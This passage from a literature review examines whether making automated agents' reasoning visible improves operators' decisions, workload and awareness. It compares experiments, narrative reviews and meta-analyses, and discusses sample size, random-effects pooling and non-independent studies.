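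Professionals are hard to recruit, so experiments with them have small samples. With 24 people who each use both displays, an experiment would miss an improvement of half a standard deviation about one time in three, and with 34 people about one time in five.

Small samples make it even harder to find out whether experience changes the effect of transparency. The army pilots varied widely in flight hours, but a comparison of two groups of 12 would miss a difference of half a standard deviation between them nearly four times in five. Vogl and colleagues also note that their sample may have included too few mid-career pilots.

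The number of decisions is another limit. The 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* made 26,200 decisions. The ship experiment would have produced only 544 judgements even if every navigator had interpreted every traffic situation. The army, nuclear and ship experiments also did not measure how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, so they cannot show whether professionals, like the students, tend to accept more correct advice with a fuller display but reject no more wrong advice.

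Participants can also differ from operators in ways unrelated to training. Chen describes an experiment by Chien and colleagues that compared people from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Transparency affected whether participants followed a planning agent's recommendations, but the effect depended on their culture. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept an opaque agent's recommendations. An interface that works for American students may therefore need changes for professionals elsewhere, even if American professionals respond to it as the students did.

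## Reviews and meta-analyses of the experiments

Reviewers disagree about what these experiments show overall. Some conclude that transparency improves decisions without adding to workload, others that too much transparency can make decisions worse, and one that there is little evidence of a general benefit. Much of the disagreement arises because they included different experiments and compared different displays.

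### Early reviews of a few experiments

Bhaskara found only five studies to review in 2017, all from the Army laboratory and its partners. Two used the IMPACT task and one used the squad robot. In the other two, by Wright and colleagues, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers or decided whether to reroute a convoy on an agent's advice.

Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in both routing studies performance got worse when the display added more information. Only the squad robot study measured awareness. Bhaskara saw no sign of longer response times or higher workload ratings, and concluded that some transparency helps but too much may overwhelm the operator.

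The convoy messages suggest a different explanation. The shortest message only recommended a change of route, the next added a reason, such as dense fog, and the longest added just the age of the report, such as one hour. Those few extra words are unlikely to overwhelm an operator, but they may leave the operator unsure whether the fog has lifted. Wright and colleagues thought this detail created ambiguity. If so, the remedy is to make the information clearer, because cutting the display back to the plan alone would remove useful reasons. The harm also did not appear in every measure. When Wright and colleagues combined hits and correct rejections, the age of the report made no difference.

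Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published a journal review of five studies in 2020. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Bhaskara's team found emerging evidence of more accurate reliance, and one possible sign of higher workload in a study that measured pupil size. Another review, which covered four models of transparency, also examined five experiments and concluded that the evidence was incomplete or inconclusive. Two experiments appeared in both reviews, so the reviews covered eight in total.

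### Seventeen studies sorted by task

Van de Merwe's team searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 that compared levels of transparency in safety-critical tasks. About half involved military tasks, and eight based their displays on the SAT model. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve studies (71%) used students or other non-experts. The reviewers classed the participants in four studies as experts, but two of those studies used car drivers. The other two used nuclear operators and airline pilots.

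Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, five found at least some improvement and none found a decline. Workload rose in two studies and fell in four, and most of the others found no reliable difference. Transparency helped people tell good proposals from bad ones in three studies. Three others found no difference in decision accuracy, and none found a decline.

The results look different when sorted by what participants had to do.

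| Task | Studies | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an agent's proposals | 6 | One study, with mixed results | No change | Better decisions in three studies, mixed results for speed |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Often better | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse with the plant-wide nuclear agent |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Little consistent effect | Little consistent effect | Rarely measured |

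Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people respond to proposals and supervise agents without adding to their workload. The evidence on supervision comes from very few research teams. Most of the favourable results are from the nuclear experiments on individual components and from two papers by T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015) on supervising drones. In those two papers, awareness improved and workload fell when operators saw the drones' past, present and projected flight paths, or a plain-language description of which parts of the flying could be done without the operator.

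For monitoring, the reviewers found one clear reduction in workload, which occurred when an automated wingman announced that it was about to support the pilot or correct an error. Knowing that help is coming may let people relax about their own task. This benefit differs from understanding how an agent reasons, although both count as transparency here.

The finding that decisions never became less accurate also depends on which tasks the review covered. None of the 17 involved routing a convoy or a team of soldiers, so the review left out the experiments behind Bhaskara's warning about too much information. And decision accuracy can stay the same while people accept more bad advice.

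Van de Merwe's team counted the results in each direction because the studies reported their statistics too unevenly to pool. This method gives a study of 10 people the same weight as one of 176, and it does not measure the size of an effect.

### Two meta-analyses from 2023

Sargent, Walters and Wickens pooled effect sizes from a much larger set of 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives their main results. "Dependence" is how often people use the automation when it is available.

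| Effect of more transparency on | Routine tasks | When the automation fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 | −0.99 |
| Trust | 0.72 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Dependence | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

If these are standardised differences, as their size suggests, the average person given more transparency made fewer errors than about 84% of people given less, which is a large benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites this meta-analysis and the narrative reviews as evidence that greater accuracy need not take more time or raise workload, but gives no effect sizes for time or workload.

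The overall figure for errors mostly describes routine tasks, which account for about 95% of the weight if it is a weighted average of the other two figures. The benefit was less than half as large when the automation failed, which fits the Recommender experiments, where people accepted more good advice but did not reject more bad advice. Dependence rose most in the failure cases, where relying on the automation is usually a mistake. Errors could still have fallen in those cases if the averages for dependence and errors come from different experiments, or if people kept using a faulty system but corrected its output. For a designer who needs operators to catch failures, the failure figure of −0.44 is therefore more relevant than −0.99.

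Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk on her doctoral research. She identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but many were not comparable or did not report usable statistics. From one set of ten comparable studies, described in her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. She found little evidence that transparency works as a principle across systems.

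In her own experiment, Rajabiyazdi similarly found no evidence that presenting a model's rationale improved performance, reliance, trust or workload. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning model. The display showed how much weight the model gave each measurement, the rules it followed, or both.

### Why the two averages differ

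The reviewers did not ask quite the same question.

| | Van de Merwe and colleagues | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 17 | 81 | 46 eligible, 10 in the set described above |
| What they included | Safety-critical tasks in peer-reviewed papers | Explanations, confidence ratings and raw data | Randomised experiments on uncertain situations where people are vulnerable to the outcome |
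| What they compared | Less and more transparent displays | Adding transparency or raising its level | Displays grouped by how many types of information they added |
| Main outcomes | Awareness, workload and performance | Errors, trust and dependence | Task performance |
| Method | Counting results | Pooling effect sizes | Pooling effect sizes with a random-effects model |

Which displays a review compares can matter as much as which studies it includes. In the first IMPACT experiment, the correct rejection rate was 26 percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the sparsest, but adding a single type of information raised it by 12 or 14 points. Rajabiyazdi apparently compared displays that differed by a single type in the ten-study analysis. Her approach is fairer when experiments add different amounts of information, but it groups the first reason an operator sees with a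 ninth item on a crowded screen, because both add one type.

Reviewers also have to decide whether a confidence rating counts as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included such ratings. The confidence labels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had no overall effect on accuracy, so pooling them with that experiment's bar charts would give a smaller average effect than using the charts alone.

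Effect sizes can even be on different scales. Suppose 64 people use both displays and the test of the difference gives F = 16. The average gain is then half a standard deviation of the individual gains. If people's scores with the two displays correlate at 0.8, the same gain is only about a third of a standard deviation of the scores themselves. A reviewer who uses the first scale will make the effects in such experiments look larger than those in experiments with separate groups.

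The number of experiments affects what a reviewer can conclude too. Rajabiyazdi used a *random-effects model*, which assumes that transparency truly helps more in some settings than in others. The pooled estimate is:

average effect = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the estimated effect in experiment *i*, vᵢ is the variance of that estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments. When τ² is large, even a large experiment gets limited weight, because it precisely estimates the effect in only one setting.

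In a hypothetical meta-analysis, the pooled effect is 0.4, the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each experiment has a standard error of 0.3.

| | 10 experiments | 81 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average effect | −0.08 to 0.88 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new setting | −1.07 to 1.87 | −0.80 to 1.60 |

With the same average effect and the same spread, a reviewer could conclude from 81 experiments, but not from 10, that transparency helps on average. Failing to find a reliable benefit in ten studies is therefore not evidence that there is none.

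The prediction interval in the lower row matters more to someone designing a new system, and Rajabiyazdi proposes using it to judge what would happen in that system. Although the 81 experiments show a clear average benefit, transparency could plausibly make performance worse in a new setting. Sargent and colleagues may therefore be right that transparency usually helps, and Rajabiyazdi may also be right that designers can't count on it.

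She had not yet checked the quality of the studies or tested for publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Correcting for that bias would normally lower the average, so the lack of a correction is unlikely to explain why her result was less favourable than that of Sargent and colleagues.

Researchers have suggested why transparency helps in some experiments and not in others, but with little evidence so far. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) found that transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance, and suggests that it may help less in fast-changing, demanding tasks. Change alone cannot explain the result, since transparency helped nuclear crews deal with disturbances in a running plant.

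The agent's reliability may also change the effect of transparency. Short discusses four experiments that varied both, and one changed the effect of the other in only two of them. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, a fuller display made people's hit rates depend less on reliability, while in Kaltenbach and Dolgov's simulated coffee factory it made trust depend more on reliability. In Short's own two experiments, 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of forecast snow, and there was only a trend towards transparency helping most with the less reliable forecast.

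### A 2025 synthesis on a different subject

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies to compare *adaptive automation*, in which tasks pass back and forth between person and machine as conditions change, with automation that keeps a fixed share of the work, or with no automation. The army pilots' agent that took over tasks when workload rose is one example. Johnson reported that adaptive automation produced moderate gains in performance (0.35) and a large reduction in workload (0.50), but these figures do not measure transparency.

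Johnson considers transparency only as a possible reason why some adaptive systems did better than others. The paper rates each system's transparency as low, moderate or high, and reports that users had better-calibrated trust in systems that showed their reasons, but it gives no effect size for this. Systems that give explanations may also have better timing or easier overrides, so the comparison cannot show that the explanations caused the better calibration. The workload figure doesn't show whether explanations save effort, because users have less to do whenever a system takes over a task.

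### Which costs recur

The table shows the effects of a fuller display compared with a sparser one in the main experiments. Dashes mark outcomes with no usable comparison.

| Experiment | Rated workload | Response time | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues, fighter pilots | Slightly higher | Longer | — |
| Mercado and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change | Down from 45% to 19% |
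| Stowers and colleagues | No significant change | Slightly longer | Less |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, squad robot | No significant change | — | — |
| Guznov and colleagues, text messages | Higher | — | — |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant components | Lower perceived complexity | Shorter | — |
| Skraaning and Jamieson, plant-wide agent | No significant change | — | — |
| Loft and colleagues | No significant change | Shorter on high-risk missions | — |
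| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | Lower | Shorter | No significant change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Lower | Shorter | No significant change (28% and 27%) |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, ship navigators | No significant change | Longer | — |

Extra time is the most common drawback in these experiments, but it is far from universal. Operators took longer when they had more to read or interpret, and less time when the display did a calculation they would otherwise have done. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their icons and charts explain why their participants got faster while people in earlier experiments, which mostly used text, did not. However, Mercado and colleagues also used graphics and found no reduction in time. Their participants did not have to do the kind of arithmetic that the Recommender's charts do for the operator.

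A review's findings also depend on which displays it compares. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students decided no faster with the medium or high display than with no extra information, but a reviewer who compared only the medium and high displays would record a time saving.

Higher workload ratings are rarer, appearing only among the pilots in Helldin's study and, mostly as physical demand, with the text messages in Guznov's. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a well-designed display will overload people who have time to read it.

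Misuse, or accepting an agent's wrong advice, fell with greater transparency in the two IMPACT experiments and hardly changed in the later experiments that measured it. The clearest exception is the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which participants accepted more wrong advice with the fuller display.

Reduced checking is a drawback that the three columns omit. It recurred among Loft's students, the airline pilots and the nuclear crews, but clearly did harm only in the nuclear simulator. Loft and colleagues count it as a benefit, but it is a hazard if the agent's information about itself is wrong and the operator no longer checks other sources.

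### No significant rise is not the same as no cost

Most of the evidence that transparency does not increase workload comes from differences that were not statistically significant. These experiments could not rule out zero difference, but they may also have been unable to rule out an increase large enough to matter.

For example, suppose 60 people rate their workload with both displays on a 100-point scale, and the fuller display averages 2 points higher. If the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +6. The difference is not significant, but a true rise of 5 points would be consistent with the data. Gegoff and colleagues report a reduction of about that size as a benefit of their display, so a possible increase of the same size should not be dismissed.

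Reviewers can miss a real effect if they only count how many studies found a significant result. Suppose a fuller display raises workload by 0.3 standard deviations, and twelve teams each test this with two groups of 30 people. Each experiment has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise, so two or three would report it and the rest would report no significant change. A reviewer might then conclude that the evidence mostly shows no effect, even though all twelve displays raised workload.

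Several experiments found significant reductions in workload, which would almost never happen if every display raised it slightly. More likely, some displays reduce workload, others increase it, and many experiments were too small to detect either effect.

To show that any rise is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a rise they would accept, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. With a limit of 5 points and the spread assumed above, an experiment in which each person used both displays would need about 56 people to have an 80% chance of doing this if the true difference were zero. With separate groups and a standard deviation of 17 points, as in the early squad robot experiment, it would need about 143 people in each group. Few of the experiments with separate groups had close to that many.

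Workload ratings can also stay flat while performance on other tasks gets worse. When a new panel takes up some of their attention, people can keep their effort steady by skipping something else, such as checking the plant's own readings. They would then give the same workload rating with or without the panel. Researchers can detect this only by measuring performance on the other tasks at the same time. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, five measured awareness, workload and performance together.

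### Related experiments are not independent evidence

Pooling works best when studies are separate attempts to answer the same question, but many of these are not separate. The 17 studies Van de Merwe reviewed include three with the squad robot, two with the IMPACT task and the two drone papers by T. Chen and colleagues. Teams reuse their software, training, scenarios and display designs, so a good chart or an easy set of questions can improve the results of several papers.

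Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula. If *n* studies come in clusters of *m*, and results within a cluster correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent studies:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 17 studies fell into clusters of three, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same cluster, they would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent studies. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for this literature. The Recommender experiments show how such a correlation could arise. Their results agree closely, but they share a laboratory, a task and much of a display. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence about that display and weaker evidence about explanations in general.

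All 17 studies used cumulative displays, which also make the results hard to pool. An experiment with four such displays allows six pairwise comparisons, which use overlapping data. A reviewer who enters all six counts one experiment several times, but a reviewer who enters only one has to justify the choice. In either case, pooling cannot separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount if none of the original experiments did. Averaging by SAT level does not help much either, because researchers have put the same information at different levels.

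Gegoff and colleagues point out that earlier experiments usually supplied both a recommendation and transparency information, so pooling their results cannot show how much the information would help without a recommendation.

Missing results are harder to correct for than overlapping ones. One study that van de Merwe's team reviewed used two workload measures and reported results from neither. Rajabiyazdi also found incomplete and selective reporting, and recommends that researchers adopt common reporting standards. If teams tend to leave out workload results when workload did not change, the average increase in workload from transparency will look larger than it is. If they leave out unwelcome increases, it will look smaller. Readers cannot tell from the published papers which omission is more common.
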